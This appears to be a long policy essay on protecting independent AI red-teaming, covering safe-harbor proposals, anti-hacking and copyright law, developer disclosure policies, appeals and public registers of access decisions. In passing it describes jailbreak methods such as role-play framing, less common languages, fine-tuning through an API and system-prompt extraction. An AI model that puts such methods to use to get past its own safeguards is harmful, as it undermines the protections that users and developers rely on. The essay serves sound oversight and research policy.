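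In mid-September 2023, about six weeks after X sued, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed academics and civil society researchers at the request of Reuters. The coalition emailed its more than 300 members and several academic mailing lists, and 167 people responded. Sheila Dang reported for Reuters that respondents described 30 canceled projects, 47 that had stalled and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, though some had little prospect of getting new data.

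Money explains more of those figures than fear does. In February 2023 Twitter told academics that it would end free access to a tool that supplied data on about 10 million tweets a month. The paid versions cost between $100 and $42,000 a month, and the cheaper ones offered less data than researchers had been getting for free. Most respondents said they had canceled or paused work because of these changes.

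The survey did find that 104 of the 167 respondents (62%) were concerned about possible legal action over their data or findings. Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* reported that about half were increasingly worried, which may refer to a slightly different question. Worry doesn't always stop a project, however. In the clearest example of an effect, a researcher studying how people on X discuss rape moved the study to another platform, partly because of legal risk and partly because of doubts about data collected without the API.

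The number of people who received the survey is unknown, and those with a ruined project had more reason to answer it. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of research on X had stopped. They are good evidence that at least dozens of projects did, and that a platform can stop research by charging for access.

The coalition's 2025 report, based on answers from 91 researchers on six continents who again chose to take part, suggests that the difficulties have persisted. Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* reports that six in ten respondents struggled to get basic data and seven in ten had safety concerns.

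AI developers still sell ordinary access by the request, so the main cause of the cancellations at X has no close equivalent in AI research. The legal worry applies more closely, because red teamers also break terms of service they have accepted. Longpre and colleagues note a related argument that OpenAI made in court. When it tried to get the New York Times' copyright suit dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But a newspaper that is suing OpenAI is a very different opponent from a doctoral student with a paper to publish.

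### The critical research that gets published anyway

Researchers regularly publish unflattering studies of leading closed models. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (October 2026) examined the risk of people using OpenAI's chatbot to help with surveillance. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (November 2026) examined whether chatbots stray into lawyers' work.

The 2024 safe harbor paper also contains plenty of counterevidence. It cites studies in which outsiders got past safeguards by using less common languages, persuading the model, or retraining it through the developer's own API. Several of the paper's co-authors had written such studies and published them despite feeling the risk. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

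This evidence rules out the strongest version of the claim, that outsiders are too afraid to criticize the leading developers, but fear could still have a smaller effect. If researchers planned 1,000 critical studies a year and fear stopped 200 of them, readers would still see 800 and might reasonably conclude that criticism was thriving.

A researcher can probably catch a chatbot giving legal advice without sending any forbidden requests. Published studies of this kind show that developers tolerate embarrassment, but they reveal less about whether people are afraid to test how a model responds to requests for help with weapons. Studies of ways around safeguards are better evidence on that question, because the researchers had to break the rules to do them.

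Comparing what the same people do with closed and open-weight models could help reveal the missing research. If they tried their most dangerous prompts only on models they had downloaded, fear of a ban would be one likely reason. Longpre and colleagues give a hint of this pattern when they report that much of the red teaming they knew of in 2024 used Meta's Llama models. These were popular because researchers could test them on their own computers without the risk of losing an account. But they give no figures, and downloading a model has technical advantages that would also attract researchers who weren't afraid of a ban.

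### Open-weight models as a way around the gate

A researcher with a downloaded model can see its score for every possible next word, and for some models can compare the versions before and after safety training. The copy also stays the same until the researcher changes it, whereas a developer may update or retire a closed model halfway through a study. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a closed chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model itself refused, a separate filter blocked the prompt, or the website cut off the answer. Someone running only the model knows that no outside filter intervened. For general questions about how language models work, an open-weight model may therefore be the better choice even for a researcher whom every developer would welcome.

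Researchers who don't need the developer's permission still face other conditions. The license for Llama 2, for example, ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation, which could deter someone from investigating copied text. Large models also need expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and needs thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A group that can't afford them has to rent computing power from a company that sets its own terms.

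This is a particular problem outside rich countries. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at best partly independent. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer block research on it, but these teams may still depend on others for computers or grants.

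Researchers can also study an open-weight model in place of a closed one of similar ability. This may be enough to show what harm people could do with such models. But if the closed model is more capable, researchers have to wait for an open-weight model to match it, and people will be using the closed model in the meantime.

Models with similar abilities can behave differently, because each developer trains its models differently and adds its own filters and instructions. A test of one company's open-weight model is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT misbehaves.

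Longpre and colleagues found that researchers preferred to test systems with millions of users, because flaws in those systems pose an immediate risk. Some weaknesses carry over between models, so a trick that defeats the safeguards of an open-weight model may well work on a closed one. But to find out, the researcher has to try it on the closed model, using an account that the developer can suspend.

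## Safe harbors for good-faith testing

A developer could remove much of that risk by promising not to punish good-faith testers. On March 5, 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who follow agreed rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend or penalize their accounts. An open letter released the same day called for both protections, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Stanford HAI.

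The idea comes from computer security. Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which says what outside hackers may test and how to report what they find, and promise not to sue anyone who follows it. A few AI developers had made such promises by 2024, but Longpre and colleagues found that most covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts. Those promises might have protected a researcher who found a way to read other people's chats, but not one who got the chatbot to produce racist abuse. The proposal covers any flaw in the system, including every kind of output the usage policy forbids.

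### What the company would promise

Under the legal commitment, the company would first promise not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone doing good-faith research under its disclosure policy. Covering threats matters because a lawyer's letter can end a project that no court would have stopped. The company would also give up any claim that the researcher had unlawfully bypassed its technical protections, and would treat the research as authorized under anti-hacking law. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research, but only for the research itself. For example, someone who had a model write a phishing email to test its safeguards would be protected for the test, but not for sending the email to a stranger.

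If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The letter seems to ask for more. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes it as calling for a safe harbor that would "indemnify" good-faith research, which to lawyers normally means covering someone's losses. The draft commitment does not oblige the company to pay anything. If a film studio sued a researcher over copied images, the researcher could show the court a supportive statement from the AI company, but would still need to pay a lawyer.

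Under the technical commitment, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts engaged in good-faith research. This is weaker than the flat promise not to sue. People decide whether to sue, but software flags many accounts, and no company can guarantee that its filters will never flag a researcher by mistake. The company would therefore offer an appeals process and restore any account it had wrongly penalized. It would also run an access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals.

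The clause aimed most directly at suppression forbids the company to limit research on the ground that it "may be against the interests of our company". A developer would break this promise if fear of bad headlines led it to turn down a study of whether its chatbot nudges users into spending more, even if it had a legal right to refuse. Without evidence of that motive, such as an internal email, the breach would be hard to prove, because the developer could object to the cost or the method instead.

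The clause also doesn't address filtering, since a developer could still reject long red-teaming studies purely because of their cost. Only the promise of independent review would help with filtering.

### What researchers would owe in return

Researchers would have to stay within the systems the company had opened to testing and report flaws promptly. They could not disrupt the service, destroy data, degrade the product for other users or invade their privacy. If a test exposed somebody else's data, they would have to stop, report the exposure immediately and delete every copy of the data.

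They would also have to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days from the report, and withhold them altogether if releasing them would break the law. The delay gives a company time to repair a flaw before criminals learn of it, which makes sense for a string of characters that switches off a model's refusals. But other AI flaws are of no use to attackers. If a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men, the women relying on the advice would be better off finding out at once. The company may also have replaced the model by the time the 90 days are up.

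The draft restricts only "vulnerability details", so a researcher might be able to publish the result without the prompts. A company that adopts the text should confirm that this is allowed.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

A promise to protect good-faith research gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic offered some legal protection to security researchers but reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. Longpre and colleagues consider removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

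Whether a researcher acted in good faith can be disputed. A good-faith researcher uses the results mainly to promote safety, but an artist who tests an image generator for copied pictures may want both to warn the public and to help other artists sue. If the company judges which motive was the main one, it will do so after seeing the results, and it will have the most reason to rule against the artist if they are embarrassing. The protection is therefore least reliable for researchers who find something embarrassing. The artist can't know the company's decision in advance and has to assume the protection won't apply.

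Under the proposal, researchers would be protected if they followed the published rules. If the company sued anyway, they would have to justify their conduct in court, so the company would not make the final decision. Longpre and colleagues took this approach from Alex Abdo and colleagues, who proposed a safe harbor for social media research in 2022. Abdo's group set conditions on how people do the research, not on who they are, so a hobbyist and a professor would have the same rights.

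Winning in court can still be slow and expensive, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate has found in its three years as a defendant. A clear safe harbor would probably help most by persuading companies not to sue. Courts are even less useful to a researcher whose account has been closed, because the study would be over long before a judge ruled. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose independent reviewers for account access, and suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance.

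### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The draft addresses two US laws in particular. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Many violations can also be crimes. A red teamer with a paid account clearly has permission to use the model, but usually not to make it produce forbidden outputs. Whether doing so exceeds authorized access is a complicated legal question. The proposed commitment would largely avoid that question by having the company declare the research authorized.

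In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover much AI research, because the department defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". That definition easily covers a trick that makes a chatbot reveal a customer's password, but probably not a chatbot's tendency to recommend men for jobs.

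HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside hackers who report flaws, pressed the department to explain how the policy applied to AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

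### The request for a copyright exemption

The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software can be copyrighted, so researchers worried that getting around a model's safeguards might count as circumvention. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption, but it was unclear whether it covered research into problems such as bias.

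In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked that it also cover research into other harmful outputs. A group of academics, including several who co-wrote the safe harbor paper, supported them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included two organizations responsible for copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the exemption would extend to disc players containing AI.

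The Register recommended refusing the request. She considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but found that section 1201 was not the obstacle to it (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024). The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024).

Researchers had described three barriers: accounts, limits on how quickly they could send requests, and safeguards against harmful answers. The Register observed that most district courts do not treat logging in with valid details as circumvention, even if the user lacks permission. A banned researcher who opens a new account may break the terms of service but does not circumvent an access control. A researcher who waits longer between requests is complying with the speed limit.

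The safeguards needed more analysis because researchers do try to defeat them. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, for example by wrapping a question about malware in a role-playing game. The Register pointed out that a nearly infinite variety of ordinary prompts pass through the same safeguards without a key or password, so the safeguards don't control access in the sense the law requires. She also found no evidence that the system processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt. Any penalty for a jailbreak comes from the company's interpretation of its own terms.

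In the Register's view, the evidence of harm also showed that the obstacle was the companies' control of closed platforms, which an exemption would not change. One research team had limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions, and it did not mention copyright law as a reason. After Midjourney banned Southen, he opened two more accounts and finished his project, and the Register saw no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. She also cited a warning by Longpre and colleagues, in the safe harbor paper itself, that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions.

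This reasoning is a setback for anyone who hoped copyright law could give researchers access to the platforms, but it should reassure researchers who were afraid to write a jailbreak. The Register worried that an exemption might wrongly imply that similar research without one was illegal. Her opinion doesn't bind courts, however, and she said she was not approving of researchers who open new accounts after a ban. She would also have had strong reservations about allowing circumvention on somebody else's servers, partly because running AI models at high volume costs the owner money.

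The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency consulted on these exemptions, agreed with the Register about accounts and speed limits but supported an exemption. It thought that at least one kind of jailbreak, tricking a model into revealing its system prompt (the hidden instructions that guide its behavior), could violate section 1201. It also gave more weight to academics' statements that the law discouraged them, which she had dismissed as too vague. In its letter to the Office, NTIA (2024) complained that companies had long used access controls for purposes unrelated to copyright, and cited software vendors "resisting research that could uncover product flaws".

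The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to return in the next round if they could show that section 1201 itself was causing harm. Petitions for that round, now under way, were due on August 24, 2026. The Office has since sorted the requests into ten classes, and supporters' first comments are due on December 7, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office's overview does not name the subjects of most classes, so it does not show whether anyone has renewed the AI request. Even if a petition succeeded, a developer could still close a researcher's account.

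### Would a safe harbor protect abusers?

Developers might reasonably fear that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues have a good answer for lawsuits, which is that the promise not to sue protects only people who followed the rules, and a court can examine their conduct afterwards. Someone who used a model to write malware and never reported the flaw would be as easy to sue as before.

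The answer is weaker for account access, because a developer has to decide quickly whether a suspicious user may continue. If a reviewer discovers a week later that a supposed red teamer was collecting instructions for a nerve agent, the user already has them. Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from abusers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor, and that a company may need to review some research beforehand. They also acknowledge that their proposal needs a fuller response to counterarguments and more evidence about the trade-offs.

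A company could reduce the danger by matching the protection to the risk. It could tolerate tests for political bias or copied pictures from any account, but require advance approval for tests involving weapons. This would make the proposal less open, since the company or an outside body would again be choosing researchers, but only for tests where a mistake could be disastrous.

A safe harbor might also encourage more people to look for ways around safeguards and publish them. The 90-day delay partly addresses this, and many researchers already hold back dangerous material. In the studies the Copyright Office reviewed, researchers had shortened harmful answers, shown only a few examples or left the answers out. Researchers now have to guess how much to reveal, so clear rules could make publication safer as well as more common.

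The delay doesn't help much when a jailbreak works on several companies' models and the researcher has told only one of them. To address this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs with legal safe harbors, and a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected.

### What a company cannot promise

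A company cannot exempt anyone from criminal law, and in some places it can be illegal to deliberately make a model produce certain images, even to test it. The draft commitment would therefore leave some of the most important tests of image generators legally dangerous. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments fill this gap with legislation or a policy for prosecutors like the one from 2022. They wrote their proposal around US law, so researchers and companies elsewhere would need to adapt it.

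A company also cannot waive somebody else's rights. If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a developer's model, neither the developer's promise not to sue nor the bank's invitation to test would bind the other company. HackerOne raised a similar problem with the Copyright Office, saying that a model's developer may welcome outside testing while the businesses that use the model do not.

The most obvious weakness of a voluntary promise is that the company can withdraw it or keep only part of it. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists concluded that few had done so. ARVA, an AI safety organization to which one of the proposal's authors belongs, still sees value in voluntary policies. It hopes that companies that handle outsiders' reports will learn to fix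 the flaws they describe, and that this could lead to deeper change.

Computer security offers some support for that hope, since the Justice Department changed its policy after researchers had campaigned for years. A published promise also gives researchers some legal protection while it lasts. A company that authorized certain tests in March would struggle to persuade a judge that running one of them in April was hacking. But the company could cancel the promise in May, and a researcher halfway through a two-year project would then have to stop or accept the legal risk.

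### What developers have promised so far

In late January 2024, before the proposal was public, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its protection for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues judged this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope ambiguous. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask what exemptions researchers had from its usage policy, and received no reply.

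Other companies had gone less far when Longpre and colleagues compared them.

| Developer in early 2024 | Research covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, model vulnerabilities and academic safety research | Unclear which tests qualified |
| Anthropic | Traditional security flaws | Anthropic alone judged good faith |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, such as extracting Llama 2's training data | Meta alone judged good faith |
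| Cohere | Deliberate attacks on its API, if researchers immediately reported forbidden outputs | No explicit promise not to sue |

In February 2025, Stanford HAI reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The finding came from the same 2024 review of seven companies, so it provides little information about what they had done in the year since.

The next substantial step came from HackerOne (2026), which is not an AI developer. On January 20, 2026, it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of commitments that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them over authorized work. The protection applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. According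 to CyberScoop, adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile to show that they participate.

These terms closely resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal. An exemption from the terms of service should also remove the usual reason for closing an account, but HackerOne's announcement does not mention appeals, account restoration, or a ban on rejecting research that might hurt the company.

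HackerOne did not name any company that had adopted the framework. It included Anthropic in a general list of its customers, but this is not evidence that Anthropic accepted the new terms. HackerOne sells AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies to invite more.

CyberScoop's report on the launch described the leading developers' own arrangements as more tightly controlled. Anthropic's disclosure policy protected people who tested for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and did no more than was needed to prove it existed. These conditions make sense for website vulnerabilities but fit research on model behavior poorly, because measuring how often a jailbreak works takes many more attempts than proving that it exists.

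Anthropic also asked researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability without giving it notice. It said it fully supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI ran a network of outside red teamers that it vetted and chose for particular jobs, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Members have permission to test what OpenAI commissions, which is very different from a general promise to leave good-faith researchers alone.

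Written permission would not be enough by itself, because a company can still close an account by mistake, as OpenAI did with log4j's. For a technical safe harbor to work, a developer would have to build that permission into its enforcement system, for example by marking registered researchers' accounts so that an employee reviews any flag before the software acts on it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

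European rules go further but cover fewer people. AI companies that choose to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or "other more innovative processes", but that the Code doesn't specify what these require.

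Charnock and colleagues suggest that the three standards correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. On that reading, a company releasing a minor update could meet best practice by letting evaluators send prompts and giving them minimal information. A company releasing a much more capable model might need to let evaluators examine the model's internals. This is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change over time.

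Companies that sign the July 2025 version of the Code also commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data or endanger public safety, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. Except in unusual cases, that procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks), half the usual period in the 2024 proposal.

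This nearly combines the legal and technical safe harbors in one commitment. However, it protects evaluators to whom a company has granted access under its own published criteria. A doctoral student testing the same model through an ordinary account would probably not be protected.

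## Appeals and public registers of access decisions

Even a developer that adopts a technical safe harbor will sometimes suspend a good-faith researcher, because its filters make mistakes. It will also reject some applications for credits, data or deeper access. The developer still makes these decisions, but an appeals process lets a researcher contest one, and a public register lets outsiders look for patterns across all of them.

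### The appeals process proposed in 2024

In Appendix C of their safe harbor paper, Longpre and colleagues sketched an appeals process that begins with researchers preregistering a study before they start it. The preregistration form lists the investigators, their institution, proof of affiliation, and the API key they will use. They also give the research focus, the timeline, and the sensitive topics on which they expect to break the usage policy.

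Suppose a doctoral student registers a three-month study of whether a chatbot will write phishing emails, and a classifier flags the account in the second week. The company checks whether the account matches a form. If the student had not registered, the company could simply suspend the account. Since there is a form, staff apply three tests:

- Does the student belong to a recognized research institution?
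- Do the flagged prompts fit the topic and dates on the form?
- Is there any evidence that the student has broken the company's disclosure policy, for example by publishing a vulnerability without telling the company beforehand?

Researchers report flaws through the same system, so staff can see those reports alongside the form.

A student who passes all three tests should normally keep the account. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account, then tell the student's supervisor or university why. The student can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer outside the company. The reviewer would apply published criteria and decide within a fair time, such as 30 days. If necessary, the company can ask the head of department whether the university stands by the work. Longpre and colleagues expect this to rule out the vast majority of malicious users.

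A tester and an abuser may send identical prompts. The form partly addresses this problem by giving the reviewer a statement of the student's purpose, written before the flag and before anyone knew the results.

Honest researchers could still fail the tests. If the student noticed that the chatbot would also write blackmail letters and investigated, the new prompts would no longer match the form, so researchers would need a quick way to amend it. A company could also abuse the disclosure test by withdrawing protection from someone who published an embarrassing result early, even if the result would not help an attacker.

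### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer now

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, describes an appeals process for all users. OpenAI "may notify" them of its reasons and, if they appeal, "may reassess" the decision. It promises to reverse any action that a user successfully appeals. In a help article on deactivated accounts, OpenAI also promises to reply "as promptly as possible".

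Safety researchers have to use the same appeals process. OpenAI doesn't say whether the person handling their appeal will see the researcher's proposal, though it has one on file for everyone who has won research credits.

In one country, the UK, OpenAI aims to review reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, though complex cases may take longer (OpenAI, *The UK Online Safety Act*). This target is much shorter than the 30 days in Appendix C.

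A quick reply to an appeal can still leave out the reason for the decision. In the forum thread *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a software developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI had rejected an appeal in less than 24 hours, never named the violation, and said it would consider no further appeals. This is one user's unconfirmed account, and the user was not a researcher. However, a red teamer who got the same reply would not know which tests to stop.

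Anthropic's own Safeguards team handles appeals. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users log in and fill out a form. Anthropic says replies are taking longer than normal and gives no deadline. Banned users can export their data, which would let a researcher save the transcripts of an unfinished study. But Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation, and a red teamer's most important transcripts are full of violations. Anthropic also bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, which adds to the risk for groups that share one.

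| | Appendix C | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a suspension | Given to the supervisor or institution | OpenAI "may" give them | Not promised on the appeals page |
| Deadline | A fair time, such as 30 days | None in general; a 10-business-day target in the UK | None |
| Reviewer | Ideally independent | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Access during the appeal | None | None promised | Data export, with restrictions |
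| Separate process for researchers | Yes | No | No |

Appeals against Anthropic's bans appear to have become more likely to succeed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026, a success rate of about 11%. The rate was about 3% in the previous six months and, according to *Platform Security* (2025), about 4% in the second half of 2024. But the number of bans also rose almost eightfold, from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the second half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Reviewers may have become more generous, or Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake. The figures don't separate researchers from spammers, so they don't show how often researchers' appeals succeed.

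### What a better appeal would include

A suspended researcher needs to know roughly which prompts led to the suspension. The developer can fairly object to publishing this, since an abuser who learned exactly what triggers a filter could avoid it. The developer could show the flagged prompts to the reviewer and give the researcher a narrower description than "Cyber Abuse", such as "requests for working malware between May 3 and May 5".

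Thirty days is reasonable for a difficult case but too long for someone testing a model in the week of its release. The developer could decide within a few days whether to restore some access and use the rest of the month to make the final decision. The restored access could exclude the disputed tests. For example, the developer could block requests about malware but let the group's translation project continue. Anthropic already does something similar in Claude Code when it sends a flagged request to an older model without closing the account. For tests involving weapons, it would be sensible to stop the work until the review ends.

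An outside reviewer matters most when the researcher has embarrassed the company, because the staff who closed the account and their colleagues have a reason to defend the decision. OpenAI reversed log4j's ban within 11 days, but only after the case had attracted public attention. Researchers would depend less on publicity if someone with no stake in the result reviewed their appeals.

### Who would still go unprotected

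Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, would probably have failed the institutional test, as would many hobbyists, especially those who work under a pseudonym. The test fits poorly with the legal half of the same proposal, which protects anyone who follows the rules.

Longpre and colleagues want companies to agree in advance on a list of acceptable institutions, with guidance from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares AI resources with researchers. The list would ideally include major international universities and smaller organizations with a record of trusted research, such as EleutherAI and Masakhane. A smaller organization could sponsor independent researchers, but it would have to vet them and take responsibility for their conduct.

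Involving the university could also work against the researcher. A department will probably defend a well-known professor's work, but a doctoral student may be less confident about an AI company writing to the head of department, particularly if the company also funds the department.

Preregistration also gives the developer advance notice of the study. A company that knows the API key and the topics could fix the one behavior the study measures, prepare a rebuttal, or give that account a more cautious version of the model. There is no documented case of a developer doing this to a preregistered researcher, but Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 showed that something similar is possible.

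Researchers could keep the plan secret until they need it by leaving the form with their university and publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the form's text. If the developer suspended their account, the researchers would hand over the form, and the developer could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had altered the plan. But the developer wouldn't know beforehand to leave the account alone, so researchers might lose a few days to a suspension before they could explain themselves.

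People who never applied for access have no decision to appeal, but appeals could help people who have an account and are afraid of losing it. The student described earlier dropped a study worth three months of work because of a 25.5% chance of losing 12 months of work. If four out of five appeals restored the account after one month, a ban would lose the student 3.2 months on average, and the expected loss would fall from just over three months to about 0.8. The study would then be well worth doing, provided the student knew how often researchers win their appeals.

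### What a register should record

Because appeals correct decisions one at a time, a developer could handle every appeal fairly and still prefer applicants whose methods rarely find problems. Longpre and colleagues proposed that access programs publish their selection criteria, guarantee a response time, justify each decision, and offer an appeals process with criteria and outcomes that the wider community can see. They hoped this would let researchers put collective pressure on a company that restricted legitimate work.

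To detect favoritism, readers would need most of the following details about each application.

| Field | What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant type | Career stage, kind of institution, past ties to the developer | Former partners get in more easily |
| Question and method | Enough detail to judge whether the study could find a serious flaw | The developer avoids certain subjects or the most searching tests |
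| Decision | Access requested and granted; refusals, withdrawals and unanswered applications | The developer approves a project but withholds the access it needs |
| Reason | The published criterion that the application failed | The developer applies a criterion to critics and overlooks it for others |
| Time taken | Dates of application, decision and first access | Critical projects wait longer |
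| Publication conditions | The developer's rights to review, redact or delay | Critics get access only on stricter terms |
| Outcome | Publications, or the fact that the project ended without any | Certain kinds of results never appear |

The research method matters as much as the question. In the invented example of the chatbot that gave unsafe advice late in long conversations, all the applicants asked the same question, and the developer's preference for one method was visible only in its refusals.

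A developer that keeps its own register could leave out awkward entries. It could make this harder by numbering applications consecutively and sending each applicant their number. Readers could then see any gaps in the numbering, and applicants could check that the developer had recorded their case correctly.

Developers seem unlikely to volunteer all this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, though the 2025 edition also changed the indicators and added companies. Two of its 100 indicators cover whether a developer discloses how it grants research credits and how it enforces its usage policy. The index has no separate indicator for appeals or refused applicants, so a company can satisfy the one on credits without revealing whom it turned down. Adding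 such an indicator would be an easy way to put some pressure on developers.

### Registers in other fields

The UK already publishes part of this information for research on government data. Anyone can download lists of accredited researchers and projects from the UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* page. The project list gives each project's name, researchers, data, secure working environment and accreditation date. The law also requires the Authority to publish the conditions that researchers must meet, according to *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a 2026 consultation by the Office for National Statistics.

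The UK register lists only approved projects and researchers, not refusals. It also lacks application dates, so readers can't work out how long anyone waited. Readers can use it to see who is using public data, but not to tell whether the people who grant access favor anyone.

Drug companies reveal more about refusals. Many share clinical trial data through an organization called Vivli, whose *Reasons for denial* lists the company, the number of studies requested, the project's title and the reason for refusal, but not the applicant's name. It lists twenty-five requests as competing with the company's own publication plans, and Boehringer Ingelheim refused ten of those. A register should reveal patterns like this, but the pattern doesn't prove favoritism. Boehringer Ingelheim may have received more requests than other companies, and the list doesn't show how many it received.

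The list explains little when the reason given is vague. Pfizer turned down a request to study serious weight gain in patients taking lorlatinib, a cancer drug it sells, saying the request was outside the scope of its data sharing policy. There may be an ordinary explanation, but a reader can't tell which part of the policy the request failed to meet.

Another data-sharing service, CSDR, publishes figures on what happened to every proposal. According to its page *Metrics*, researchers submitted 757 proposals between May 2013 and the end of March 2024. Companies and other sponsors turned down 26 at the initial check, and an independent panel rejected another 91 or told the applicants to resubmit. But 218 proposals, almost twice as many as those two groups combined, ended before the data was ready because the applicant withdrew or CSDR received no response.

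Many of those researchers may have lost their funding or found better data, but others may have grown tired of answering questions. An AI developer could discourage a project without refusing it by repeatedly asking for more information, so a register should include withdrawals and the length of each stage. For proposals submitted to CSDR in 2021, initial checks by sponsors and funders took two months on average, while the independent panel took one.

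### Protecting unpublished ideas

Researchers have good reason to keep their plans off a public website. A rival could copy an original idea, and a description of an unpatched weakness could help an attacker. Refused applicants have the most to lose, because they may still be looking for another way to do the study.

Data-sharing services differ in how much they publish about the proposals they refuse. On its page *Did Not Meet Requirements*, CSDR gives only a proposal number, the company and the reason for each refusal. This protects the researcher's idea but prevents readers from seeing what kind of research the companies refuse. Vivli publishes the project titles, which are more informative but make the ideas easier to copy.

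An AI developer could publish each register entry in two parts. It would release the applicant type, broad subject, decision and dates immediately, and the full question and method when the researcher published or after a fixed period, perhaps a year. Refused applicants could ask for a longer delay, or release the details early if they wanted to complain. The applicant should make this choice, since a developer could use delay to hide embarrassing refusals.

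Leaving out names won't always make an applicant anonymous. If only one nonprofit in a country studies the internals of AI models, an entry listing "nonprofit, interpretability" and the country would identify it. Broader categories would help, but they would also make bias harder to detect.

The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Improving transparency in the use of health data for research* (2022) recommends a similar approach to exceptions, although its standard covers only approved uses of data. It advises organizations to keep delayed and private entries rare, disclose how many there are and what types of organization they involve, and have members of the public check whether each delay is reasonable.

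### Too few cases to prove bias

Even a complete register might not show whether a developer disfavors critical research if there were few applicants. Suppose 40 researchers apply for deep access, and half of them plan studies that could seriously embarrass the developer. The developer approves four of those 20 and eight of the other 20, so critics appear half as likely to be approved. But if the developer had chosen the 12 at random, it would have approved four or fewer of the potentially embarrassing studies about 15% of the time. With 400 applicants and the same approval rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times.

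Statistics could therefore be useful for a credit program with hundreds of applicants, but not for one with four embedded evaluators. Even in a large program, someone has to decide which proposals could embarrass the developer. To keep that judgment fair, whoever classifies them shouldn't know which proposals the developer approved.

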